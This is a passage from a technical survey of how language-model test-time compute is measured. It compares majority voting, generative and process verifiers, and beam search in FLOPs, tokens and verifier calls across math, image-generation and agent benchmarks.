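| Qwen3-32B | 98,900 | 89,600 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33,100 | 35,800 | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50,300 | 31,600 | 26.7% | 43.3% |

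The token counts are averages over all four datasets. For the first four models, the two methods' token counts are within about 10% of each other, so equal samples closely approximate equal tokens. For DeepSeek-Chat, beam search uses 59% more tokens. Majority voting is more accurate in every row, and no plausible correction for length would reverse that. However, the gaps of 6.7 points are differences of two questions out of 30.

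Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the best strategy does not depend on the question's difficulty, but they compared only majority voting, variants that vote over only the shortest or longest answers, and beam search without a verifier. Their conclusion does not necessarily contradict the case for compute-optimal selection, because they did not test the choice between best-of-N and PRM-guided beam search, which accounted for the PaLM result. When Liu and colleagues tested that choice, difficulty mattered for generators of up to 32 billion parameters but not at 72 billion.

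## Majority voting against verifiers, with verification charged in FLOPs

A PRM scores a solution in one pass over the text. A generative verifier writes out a check of the solution, and researchers often sample dozens of checks per solution and average the verdicts. Verification then uses far more compute than generation, so a comparison at equal numbers of solutions leaves out most of the compute. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that a generative verifier did better than majority voting at equal numbers of solutions, but that voting did better at equal FLOPs except at large budgets.

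### One experiment, two budgets

Singhi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve problems and a fine-tuned copy of it to check the solutions. To make the training data, they had the model solve each of the 7,500 MATH training problems four times. GPT-4o then wrote four step-by-step checks of every solution, with the reference solution in its prompt. They kept only checks with the right verdict, and equal numbers of "yes" and "no". The fine-tuned verifier ends each check with "yes" or "no". A solution's score is the probability the verifier gives to "yes", averaged over its checks, and the system returns the solution with the highest score, as in best-of-N.

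The main test used 128 random MATH problems, with up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 verifications per solution. With the same number of solutions, the verifier with 32 verifications did better than majority voting, and it needed only a quarter as many solutions to match voting.

To charge for verification, suppose a solution takes T_S tokens and a verification takes T_V. The generator and the verifier have the same number of parameters, P. By the 2P rule, S solutions with V verifications each take

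2P · (S · T_S + S · V · T_V) FLOPs.

Writing λ for the ratio T_V/T_S turns this into 2P · T_S · S(1 + λV). The factor 2P · T_S is the compute for one solution, so dividing by it gives the cost in units of one solution:

C(S, V) = S(1 + λV).

Majority voting does no verification (V = 0), so it uses S units of compute, one per solution. Singhi and colleagues set λ = 2 for the fine-tuned verifier. At that setting, one verification per solution triples the compute, and 32 solutions with 32 verifications each take 32 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 2,080 units, compared with 32 for voting over the same solutions.

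By this formula, a verifier that matches voting with a quarter of the solutions, but checks each one 32 times, uses 65/4, or about 16, times as much compute as voting. When the number of verifications can vary too, the verifier needs 8 times the compute to match voting. To beat voting's best result by 3.8%, it needs 128 times the compute.

The factor of 128 probably reflects the size of the experiment. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the largest search that Singhi and colleagues ran used 256 × 65 = 16,640 units, or 130 times as much compute. A larger experiment might have found a bigger gain at a bigger multiple. Extra compute could not have closed the gap for voting, which had already leveled off.

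They repeated the comparison with other models and tests:

| Model and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly 100% | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
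| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | GPQA Diamond | — | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The abstract's statement that the verifier needs "up to 8×" the compute to match voting fits the main experiment, but two other rows exceed it. Most of the gains are also small for the number of problems, which makes the individual multiples uncertain. If the gains are percentage points, 3.8% of the 128 MATH problems is about five problems, and 2.5% of the 64 GPQA problems is fewer than two. The finding that voting wins at small budgets is firmer because it recurs in all six settings.

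### Where verification helps

When a generator's most common answer is wrong, more samples make majority voting more likely to return it, but a good verifier can still pick out the rare correct solution. This should matter most on hard problems, where Singhi and colleagues found the largest gains. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, the verifier with 32 verifications improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled voting's success rate, although it had trained only on the easier MATH problems. However, relative gains look large when the starting rate is low.

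*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as generators and as verifiers and found that verifiers accept correct solutions less reliably as problems get harder. A strong generator's errors are also harder to detect. Verification gave limited gains with strong generators and at both extremes of difficulty, even when GPT-4o was the verifier. The hardest MATH problems are hard for an 8-billion-parameter model, but they may not be at the hard extreme for the wider range of models in this study.

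The quality of the verifier also affects how much compute is needed. In most of their settings, Singhi and colleagues needed at least 32 verifications per solution for good results, and they suggest that single verdicts are noisy. Their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifier reached the same accuracy as the version that was only prompted, with up to 16 times less compute. Using fewer verifications saves a lot of compute, because at λ = 2 each one takes as much as generating two more solutions.

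Verifying only the doubtful answers also saves compute. If a system sends a fraction f of its solutions to the verifier, total compute falls to S(1 + fλV). *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) tests several rules for deciding which answers to check. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all of them reached 94.47% accuracy while verifying about 3% of answers, which adds about 6% to the compute with one verification per checked answer at λ = 2. Selective checking was the best way to repair answers after generation on the math tests, but allowing a longer first attempt was on the best frontier of accuracy against compute. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, verification lowered accuracy by 4.17 points, while voting over five answers raised it by 1.88 points at about five times the tokens.

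### Dividing a budget between solutions and verifications

Once the budget is large enough for verification to pay, it can go to many solutions with few checks each or to few solutions with many checks. Too few solutions may include no correct one, and too few checks may fail to identify it. Singhi and colleagues looked for the best division with a method that earlier researchers had used to divide training compute between model size and data:

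1. Fix the number of solutions, s, and measure the success rate as the number of verifications, v, doubles repeatedly.
2. Plot the success rate against the cost s(1 + λv), with one curve for each value of s.
3. Smooth the curves and interpolate between the measured points.
4. At each budget, find the curve with the highest success rate. Its s is the best number of solutions for that budget.
5. Fit a power law to these values, S_opt ∝ C^a.
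6. Repeat with the roles of solutions and verifications exchanged, which gives V_opt ∝ C^b.

On MATH they obtained these exponents:

| Model | a (solutions) | b (verifications) | a/b | Growth in solutions for 10× budget | Growth in verifications for 10× budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 3.7× | 2.5× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 4.9× | 2.7× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 2.3 | 5.6× | 2.1× |

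Singhi and colleagues conclude that solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times faster than verifications. This is a ratio of exponents, so it doesn't mean that a system should have twice as many solutions as verifications. The figure for Qwen is a little above their range.

The formula for C gives a rough check on the fits. When verification dominates, C is close to λSV, so the two exponents should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.96, 1.12 and 1.07. Under the same approximation, the exponents barely depend on λ, because halving λ roughly halves C for every combination and leaves the slopes unchanged. The comparison with voting does depend on λ, because changing λ changes the verifier's FLOPs but not voting's.

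### Token limits and measured lengths

Singhi and colleagues set λ from the maximum lengths they allowed, not the average lengths of the texts. The limit was 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check by the fine-tuned verifier, which gives λ = 2. They chose the longer limit for checks because GPT-4o's checks tended to be longer than the solutions. For the prompted verifiers, the two limits were equal, so λ = 1. If most texts end well before the limit, the limit is a poor estimate of their average length.

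Montgomery and colleagues measured Heimdall, a generative verifier trained from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. One check by Heimdall took about 1.55 times as many FLOPs as one solution from that reasoning model. A verifier that writes short checks could have a much lower ratio, such as 0.4. The ratio changes the cost of the earlier example considerably:

| Ratio λ | Basis | Cost of 32 solutions with 32 verifications each | Multiple of voting over 32 |
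|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | hypothetical, short checks | 442 | 14 |
| 1 | token limits, prompted verifiers | 1,056 | 33 |
| 1.55 | measured FLOPs, Heimdall | 1,619 | 51 |
| 2 | token limits, fine-tuned verifiers | 2,080 | 65 |

If the fine-tuned Llama verifier had λ = 0.4, it would match voting at about twice the compute instead of 8 times, and the gain of 3.8% would take about 27 times the compute instead of 128. It would match voting at equal compute only if λ fell to about 0.2. These estimates slightly overstate the compute the verifier needs, because they keep the numbers of solutions and verifications fixed, and a system whose checks used less compute could choose a better combination. At realistic lengths, voting would probably still have an advantage at small budgets, but the size of that advantage might change. λ is unlikely to be as low as 0.4 for this verifier, though, because it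 was trained on checks that tended to be longer than the solutions.

The formula also leaves out the tokens the verifier reads. A check begins with the problem and the solution, and reading a token takes about as many FLOPs as writing one. If the verifier reads the solution again for every check, the total compute becomes S(1 + (1 + λ)V). The example with λ = 2 takes 3,104 units instead of 2,080, and with λ = 0.4 it takes 1,466 instead of 442. If all 32 checks of a solution share one cached reading, reading adds only 32 units in either case. Short checks therefore save a much smaller share of the compute when the verifier has no cache.

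Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, counted input and output tokens for a more elaborate system, which rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps, has model judges examine them, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. On 100 GPQA questions, the system averaged 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per question. A single attempt by the solver averaged 5,284 and 795. The system used about 8 times as many output tokens as a single attempt, but about 19 times as many tokens in total.

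Gupta and colleagues gave voting a smaller budget than the verification system. With 8 attempts, voting answered only the 35% of questions on which the attempts agreed most, and got 82.9% of those right. The verification system also answered 35% and got 87.6% of those right. The 95% interval for the 4.8-point difference is −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. With 30 attempts, voting answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right, but it used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as the verification system. Token counts are only a rough guide to FLOPs here, because the system combines models of different sizes.

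### A verifier that writes nothing

Montgomery and colleagues avoid most of the verification cost with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads a solution and outputs a single number. Their FLOP counts include attention. For 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem, the average costs are:

| Operation | FLOPs | Relative to generation |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Scoring them with the small verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
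| Checking each once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.55 |

One pass by Heimdall thus takes about 76 times as many FLOPs as scoring with the small verifier. Much of the difference comes from Heimdall having about 21 times as many parameters. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from the amount of text each model processes. By the 2P rule, a score-only verifier of Heimdall's size would add more than 40% to the FLOPs used for generation.

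The small verifier is a poor judge on its own. With 32 solutions, best-of-N does worse than voting on three of the four tests, so Montgomery and colleagues combine its scores with the vote. One of their methods is a weighted vote, the same as the weighted best-of-N that Snell and colleagues used. The other, pessimistic verification, takes the average score of all solutions that share an answer and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

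average score − α · ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of solutions with that answer, N is the total number of solutions and α = 0.5. With N = 32, an answer that occurs once loses 0.87 and one that occurs ten times loses 0.16. A high score for a single odd solution is then rarely enough to win.

| Method, 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
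| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The combined methods improve on voting by 0.5 to 2.5 points here. With other numbers of solutions, the gain on AIME 2025 reaches 5.1 points. Computing the scores adds about 2% to the compute, which is less than voting would need to generate one more solution, so almost any gain justifies it.

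Heimdall also used voting, through its own version of pessimistic verification. It did best on AIME 2025 with two checks per solution, but even then the small verifier combined with voting was better at budgets below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. At that budget, the small verifier can judge about 34 solutions, while Heimdall with two checks can judge only 8 or 9. The small verifier's advantage grew at smaller budgets, to 2.5% at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 6.1% at 5 × 10¹⁵. With one check per solution, Heimdall did not match the small verifier with voting in searches of up to 128 solutions.

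Above the threshold, extra solutions add little, and verification with Heimdall beats majority voting. This agrees with the result of Singhi and colleagues, although the verifier now overtakes majority voting at a much smaller compute budget. Two checks at λ = 1.55 multiply the compute per solution by 4.1, whereas 32 checks at λ = 2 multiply it by 65. Part of the reason may be that Singhi and colleagues used their generative verifier only for best-of-N and didn't combine its scores with a vote.

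A generative verifier can also save compute if it is smaller than the generator and lets the search stop early. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10. The system generates two solutions and continues only if the verifier judges both to be wrong. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, it reached 77% on AIME 2025 with 75% of the tokens that voting used. Each verifier token takes about a quarter as many FLOPs as a generator token. Even if that 75% excludes the verifier's tokens, the system uses fewer FLOPs than voting unless the verifier processes at least as many tokens as voting generates.

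### Token savings with a PRM larger than the generator

Searches with small generators often use a larger verifier. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests generators of 1.5, 3 and 4 billion parameters with a PRM of 7 billion. It reports both generated tokens and estimated FLOPs, so readers can see how a token saving changes once they include the PRM's compute.

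Their method, VGSC, guides each solution while the generator is writing it:

1. The generator proposes one next step.
2. The PRM estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and a second model estimates the probability Q that a continuation from there will reach the right answer.
3. The search accepts the step with probability (V · Q)^α. A larger α makes it more selective.
4. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to a limit of five. If all five fail, the search picks one of them at random, favoring those with higher scores.
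5. After completing five solutions in this way, the search takes a majority vote.

Beam search with five beams and five candidates per beam always generates 25 candidates at each level. VGSC saves tokens because it can accept the first proposal without generating the other four.

Fadeeva and colleagues estimate compute as 2 × (generated tokens + prompt tokens) × the parameters of all models in use, assuming that each verifier caches what it has read. Voting with the 3-billion-parameter generator, Llama 3.2 3B, therefore takes 6 billion FLOPs per token, and adding a 7-billion-parameter PRM for beam search raises this to 20 billion. VGSC also needs a second verifier for Q, a copy of the PRM in which training changed only the last 4 of 28 layers. The two verifiers could therefore share one pass through the first 24 layers. The estimate assumes they do and counts them as 8 billion parameters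 together, but the experiments ran them separately, which used 14 billion.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH include these, with compute in TFLOPs (10¹² FLOPs) per problem. The last row applies the same formula to two separate verifiers:

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 25 solutions | 50.9% | 15,288 | 92 |
| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 57.3% | 15,260 | 307 |
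| Beam search scored by V | 52.3% | 42,567 | 853 |
| Beam search scored by Q, then majority vote | 65.7% | 15,270 | 307 |
| VGSC, α = 5, shared layers | 67.4% | 33,158 | 732 |
| VGSC, α = 5, separate verifiers | 67.4% | 33,158 | 1,131 |

VGSC generates 22% fewer tokens than beam search scored by V, but under the shared-layer estimate it saves only 14% of the FLOPs. The actual experiments used separate verifiers, and with those VGSC takes 33% more FLOPs than beam search. It is still 15 points more accurate, which may well be worth the extra compute.

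VGSC saves no tokens compared with the other methods in the table. It generates 2.2 times as many tokens as voting over 25 solutions and takes 7.9 times as many FLOPs, or 12 times with separate verifiers. Beam search scored by Q and followed by a vote comes within 1.7 points of VGSC's accuracy with less than half the compute on either measure.

Weighted voting with the PRM generates the same number of tokens as plain voting and is 6.4 points more accurate, so the improvement appears to need no extra compute when tokens are the unit. But it uses 3.3 times as many FLOPs, enough for plain voting over about 83 solutions. VGSC uses enough FLOPs for plain voting over about 200 solutions, or about 300 if it has separate verifiers. The published comparison stops at 25 solutions, and plain voting improved from 38.6% to 50.9% between 5 solutions and 25. More votes might close part of the gap, so these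 results do not show which method is best at equal FLOPs.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, Qwen2.5 Math, the choice of unit reverses the compute comparison even against plain voting. VGSC generates 6% fewer tokens than voting over 25 solutions (13,839 against 14,778) but takes 5.9 times as many FLOPs (265 TFLOPs against 45). Its accuracy on MATH is higher, at 81.2% against 76.5%.

With a much smaller verifier, generating fewer tokens does save FLOPs. Fadeeva and colleagues also tested ReProbe, a verifier of about 19 million parameters that reads the generator's internal states. With this verifier and α = 10, VGSC generated 30% fewer tokens on MATH than voting over 25 solutions and took 28% fewer FLOPs, even with two probes running. But the small verifier helped less with accuracy. Across all five tests, VGSC averaged 54.9%, slightly below voting's 55.5%. With α = 20, it averaged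 56.2% and, by the same formula, took about 25% fewer FLOPs than voting.

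## Searches budgeted by the number of model and verifier calls

Counting calls is simpler than calculating FLOPs, which requires model sizes, text lengths and assumptions about caching. The search only has to increment a counter each time it queries a model. The count is a good measure of compute only when every call takes about the same amount of work.

### Sixty-four verifier calls on MATH

Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, treats verifier calls as the main cost of a search. A search that branches at every step produces many partial solutions, and checking each one may require a large model or an external tool. Qu therefore tries to reach high accuracy with few checks. The method builds a solution from moves, which are operations with explicit arguments instead of free text. At each point in the solution it goes through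 these steps:

1. Propose candidate moves.
2. Discard any move that breaks a fixed rule, for example by using an undefined symbol or contradicting a known constraint. This takes no verifier calls.
3. Rank the remaining moves by their estimated distance from the goal plus a learned correction.
4. Send only the top k moves to the verifier. The method raises k where the scores are more spread out, which Qu takes as a sign of uncertainty.
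5. Apply the best move that the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, try again or backtrack.

The generator was Llama 3.2 1B and the verifier was a PRM. Qu tested the method on 500 MATH problems:

| Method | Verifier calls listed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | — | 30.6% |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 42.4% |
| Majority voting, 64 solutions | 64 | 44.6% |
| Beam search | 64 | 51.8% |
| Qu's method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

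Qu's method solved 17 more problems than beam search with 30% fewer calls. The 44% reduction reported in the abstract doesn't match these figures.

The 64 listed for majority voting must be the number of solutions, because voting makes no verifier calls. Voting still beats best-of-64, so using this PRM to choose among complete solutions was worse than not using it.

Each call covers a complete solution in best-of-64 but only a partial one in beam search, and Qu's description leaves unclear how many partial solutions beam search checked in total. Qu measures compute as the sum of queries across all steps, so the total should have been 64. But Qu also gives every method the same number of generations and follows the beam search of Snell and colleagues, in which a budget of 64 means 64 candidates at every step.

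A rough estimate shows how much this matters. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, report compute figures for MATH that imply solutions of about 12 steps with 40 tokens each. They used a different generator, so the ratios are more useful here than the absolute numbers:

| Search | Verifier calls | Generated tokens | Tokens the PRM reads without a cache |
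|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 30,720 | 30,720 |
| Beam search, 64 partial solutions in total | 64 | 2,560 | 16,640 |
| Beam search, 64 candidates at every step | 768 | 30,720 | 199,680 |
| Qu's method, 64 moves proposed | 44.8 | 2,560 | 11,600 |

If beam search checked 64 partial solutions in total, it generated a twelfth as much text as best-of-64 and was 9.4 points more accurate. That would be a much stronger result than it appears from the equal call counts. If it checked 64 candidates at every step, it generated as much text as best-of-64 but made twelve times as many verifier calls as the table lists. Qu's method would then make 94% fewer calls than beam search, provided that 44.8 is a true total.

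The last row is based on the assumption that Qu's full method proposes as many moves as a simpler version that verified every move and used 64 calls. If so, selective verification reduces the verifier's work but not the generator's. Qu also measured what each part of the method contributes. Verifying every move gave 45.0% accuracy. Discarding moves that break a rule reduced the calls to 58 and raised accuracy to 47.6%. Ranking with a fixed k gave 51.8% with 54 calls, and the variable k gave 55.2% with 44.8 calls.

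The call count leaves out the compute used for ranking. To score a move, the method runs the generator's network over the resulting state, which is about as much text as the PRM would read to judge the same move. Ranking and the variable k together save about 13 verifier calls per problem but require about 58 of these scoring passes. If the PRM is about as large as the generator, and the passes cannot reuse stored results, ranking takes more FLOPs than it saves. It may still be worthwhile for the gain in accuracy. It would save compute if the verifier were a much larger model or a slow tool, the situation that motivates the method, but Qu's experiment used a PRM.

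### Token steps and verifier calls in image generation

A budget that includes both generator and verifier calls accounts for the compute used in generation, but it requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of call. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* studies models that generate an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. It counts each token step and each verifier call as one function evaluation.

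In most such models, each token describes one square of a grid, so the first tokens show only the top left corner. With ordered tokens, the first few decode to a rough version of the whole image, and later tokens add detail. A verifier such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a caption, can therefore judge an unfinished image more reliably.

The paper gives a mathematical bound that explains when a call on a partial image is useful. Suppose the search drops the beginning of the best possible image at some step. The final score then falls short of the best possible score by at most

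2 · Λ · ε + η,

where Λ is the fastest rate at which the verifier's score can change as the image changes, ε is the largest distance between the partial image and any of its completions, and η is the loss from imperfect search after that step. Training for ordered tokens keeps ε small. With grid tokens, most of the image is still undetermined at an early step, so ε can be large and an early verifier call may be misleading.

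For images of T tokens, the numbers of function evaluations are:

- best-of-N: NT + N
- beam search: Tk + (T/s)kM
- lookahead search: Tk + (T/s)kM(1 + L)

Here k is the number of beams, M is the number of candidates per beam, s is the number of tokens between checks, and L is the number of extra tokens generated before each check.

Take beam search with T = 128, k = 4, M = 8 and s = 1. It needs 128 × 4 = 512 token steps and 128 × 4 × 8 = 4,096 verifier calls, or 4,608 evaluations in all. Best-of-36 needs about the same total, but 4,608 of its evaluations are token steps and only 36 are verifier calls. The two searches have equal budgets only if a verifier call costs as much as a token step. If it costs r token steps instead, the equivalent best-of-N has

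N = (512 + 4,096r) / (128 + r).

| Cost of a verifier call, in token steps | Equivalent best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 10 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 1,800 |

Beam search might easily beat best-of-7 and still lose to best-of-300.

The weight given to a verifier call also affects how lookahead compares with beam search. With L = 8, the same search takes 37,376 evaluations, 8.1 times as many as beam search. If a verifier call counts as ten token steps, lookahead's total is only 1.8 times that of beam search, because the extra tokens are then a smaller part of the total.

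Two of the paper's own searches are equally lopsided. Its images have up to 256 tokens, and its beam search uses k = 5 and M = 10. With a check after every token, beam search takes 1,280 token steps and 12,800 verifier calls. The largest best-of-N search generates 50 images, which takes 12,800 token steps and 50 verifier calls. The totals, 14,080 and 12,850, are similar, even though the first is mostly verifier calls and the second is mostly token steps. With only nine checks per image, beam search makes 450 verifier calls, so the weight matters less.

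The main finding about ordered tokens is less sensitive to the weight. On 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, beam search with 32 checks raised the CLIP score from 80.4 to 93.4 with ordered tokens, but only from 79.1 to 81.6 with grid tokens. CLIP also guided the search, so these gains may overstate the improvement in the images. Both models used the same search and so made the same number of calls of each kind, which makes the comparison fair as long as decoding a partial image takes about the same compute for both. The claim that beam search is the most compute-efficient method for ordered tokens is less certain, because it rests on comparing searches with very different mixtures of calls.

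*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* also measures running time. On one graphics processor, a verifier call takes 28 milliseconds with CLIP, 59 with a model of human preferences called ImageReward, and 181 with a rule-based checker that finds objects in the image. Using the generator's own token probabilities as the score takes 0.06 milliseconds. Each counts as one evaluation, although the slowest takes about 3,000 times as long as the fastest.

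In complete searches, the verifier's own running time was negligible. Best-of-N spent most of its time generating tokens. As beam search made more checks, it spent most of its time decoding tokens into images, because the decoder makes several passes and has to run before an image verifier can score anything. The formulas have no term for decoding, so a decoder that needed only one pass would make beam search faster without changing its evaluation count. Each verifier call requires decoding, which can be slow, so the measurements do not support the paper's argument that the verifier's small share of the time justifies counting all evaluations equally.

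The paper uses GFLOPs (billions of FLOPs) only to compare generators of different sizes. Counting evaluations would not work there because the largest generator, with 3.4 billion parameters, needs about 16 times as much arithmetic per token step as the smallest, with 212 million. When both used best-of-N on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colors and positions, a generator with 530 million parameters and many samples outperformed the largest generator with few. The best model size grew roughly as the 0.44 power of compute, so ten times the compute favored a generator about 2.8 times as large. The comparison did not include beam search, so it cannot show whether beam search beats best-of-N at equal FLOPs.

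### Consulting the verifier less often

Chen and colleagues treat the frequency of verifier calls as a setting to optimize. They noticed that PRM scores often barely change from one step to the next. In their measurements, more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. Their method, Variable Granularity Search (VG-Search), consults the verifier once every g steps:

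1. Score B₁ × B₂ candidates and keep the best B₁.
2. Extend each survivor by g − 1 steps, with one continuation each and no verifier calls.
3. Generate B₂ alternatives for the next step of each survivor.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete.

With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search. At the other extreme, where g is the length of the whole solution, it is best-of-N only if B₂ = 1, though Chen and colleagues equate the two without that condition. If B₂ is larger, the search writes B₁ solutions and branches at only one step of each.

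For solutions of L steps with T tokens per step, their formula for compute is

FLOPs = 2 · B₁ · (L/g) · [T · (g − 1 + B₂) · P(generator) + α · B₂ · P(verifier)].

The factor L/g is the number of rounds. In each round, every survivor requires g − 1 extension steps and B₂ alternative steps, and the verifier scores B₂ candidates per survivor. The quantity α is in effect the number of tokens each verifier call processes. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 for a PRM because a PRM outputs only one score. But the PRM has to process the new steps before scoring them, and without a cache it has to process the whole solution so far.

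The following table shows how much this assumption matters for a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. It uses 12 steps of 40 tokens, B₁ = 16 and B₂ = 4:

| Search | Verifier calls | Generated tokens | FLOPs relative to best-of-64, α = 1 | FLOPs relative to best-of-64, PRM reads all text at each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 30,720 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Beam search (g = 1) | 768 | 30,720 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
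| VG-Search, g = 2 | 384 | 19,200 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| VG-Search, g = 3 | 256 | 15,360 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| VG-Search, g = 4 | 192 | 13,440 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

With α = 1, the 768 verifier calls in beam search make up only 0.5% of its compute, so making fewer calls saves almost nothing directly. The savings come from the generator, because the search drops three quarters of the candidates before extending the rest. If the PRM is uncached and rereads all the text, VG-Search with g = 3 uses 57% less compute than beam search, up from 50%, but only 15% less than best-of-64, down from 50%.

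Chen and colleagues tested the method on 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator. They chose g for each difficulty level and budget, using a separate set of 250 problems. The last column uses their own compute estimates:

| Generation budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | VG-Search | VG-Search compute relative to beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
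| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 3.1 points over beam search and 3.6 over best-of-N, with more than 52% fewer FLOPs. They got the 3.6-point gain by choosing g on the test problems themselves; when they chose it on the separate set, the largest gain over best-of-N was 3.2 points. The gain over DVTS, which divides the budget among separate small beam searches, was less than one point at every budget.

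The best frequency of verifier checks depends on the generator. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with a check every three steps, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B needed one at every step. Harder MATH problems required more frequent checks, but on the still harder AIME problems, less frequent checks often did better at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AIME problems benefit from broader exploration, or that the PRM judges their individual steps less reliably.

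They also compared a 7-billion-parameter PRM consulted every two steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM consulted at every step. The larger PRM did worse at small budgets and better at large ones. A budget in verifier calls would favor the larger PRM, since each of its calls would count the same as a call to the smaller one.

### Where verifier calls are the scarce resource

Verifier calls can take up much of the budget when each one processes a long record. The record of a software agent's attempt to fix a bug includes the agent's reasoning, the files it read, the output of its commands and its changes to the code. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that attempted each of 500 real software issues 16 times. In the standard procedure for choosing among the attempts, a verifier model reads all 16 and keeps half. The system then runs existing and newly generated tests,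 and picks the surviving attempt with the highest verifier score.

For an agent called DeepSWE-Preview, one verifier call used an average of 51,700 tokens. Sixteen calls used about 827,000 tokens per issue, almost as many as the 850,000 the agent used to generate the attempts. With test generation included, selection used 1,035,000 tokens, more than generating the attempts. Verification is a smaller share of the total in FLOPs because the verifier has 14 billion parameters and the agent's model has 32 billion. By the 2P rule, the sixteen calls take about 43% as much arithmetic as generating the attempts.

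Han and colleagues replace the first round of verification with a filter that reuses the internal states the agent's model computed during each attempt. The filter compares these states with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts, and combines the result with a small trained model's score. The full verifier then checks only the attempts that pass both the filter and the tests, about four per issue.

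This reduced verifier calls by 76% and verifier tokens by 78%. The savings are similar because the verifier reads one complete attempt per call, so the number of calls is a good measure of its work in this system. Total selection tokens fell by only 62%, since generating tests still took about 210,000 tokens per issue. The share of issues solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of four issues. With a different agent, R2EGym, the filter halved the selection tokens, but the share solved was 47.7%, compared with 49.7% for the best conventional verifier.

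Requests to a search service may be the limiting resource for agents that look up answers on the web. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measures compute in tool calls. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, the model GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 tool calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one.

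Checking answers was also a better use of additional calls than making more attempts. A majority vote over 8 attempts was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing the attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original 8 answers took about 100 calls, and weighting the vote by the resulting scores raised accuracy to 45%.

The figures for this experiment imply about 23 calls per additional attempt and 12 per check, so finding an answer took about twice as many calls as checking one, rather than four times as many. The attempts were shorter here partly because Zeng and colleagues limited each to 50 calls. On some tasks, checking an answer takes almost as many calls as finding one. With the model K2 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, finding an answer took 6.2 calls and checking one took 5.8.

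Tool calls also differ in quality. In this system, a second model reads the web pages and extracts the relevant information for the agent. When Zeng and colleagues replaced K2 with GPT-4o-mini as this second model, the number of tool calls stayed about the same, but accuracy fell from 19% to 12%. Equal tool-call budgets therefore make a comparison of search strategies fair only if the strategies use the same tool.

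In research mathematics, the scarce verifier may be a human expert. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use an automated verifier to decide which proofs an expert should read. The goal is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting very few valid ones. If a fraction p of the proofs are valid, the number of expert reviews per valid proof kept is

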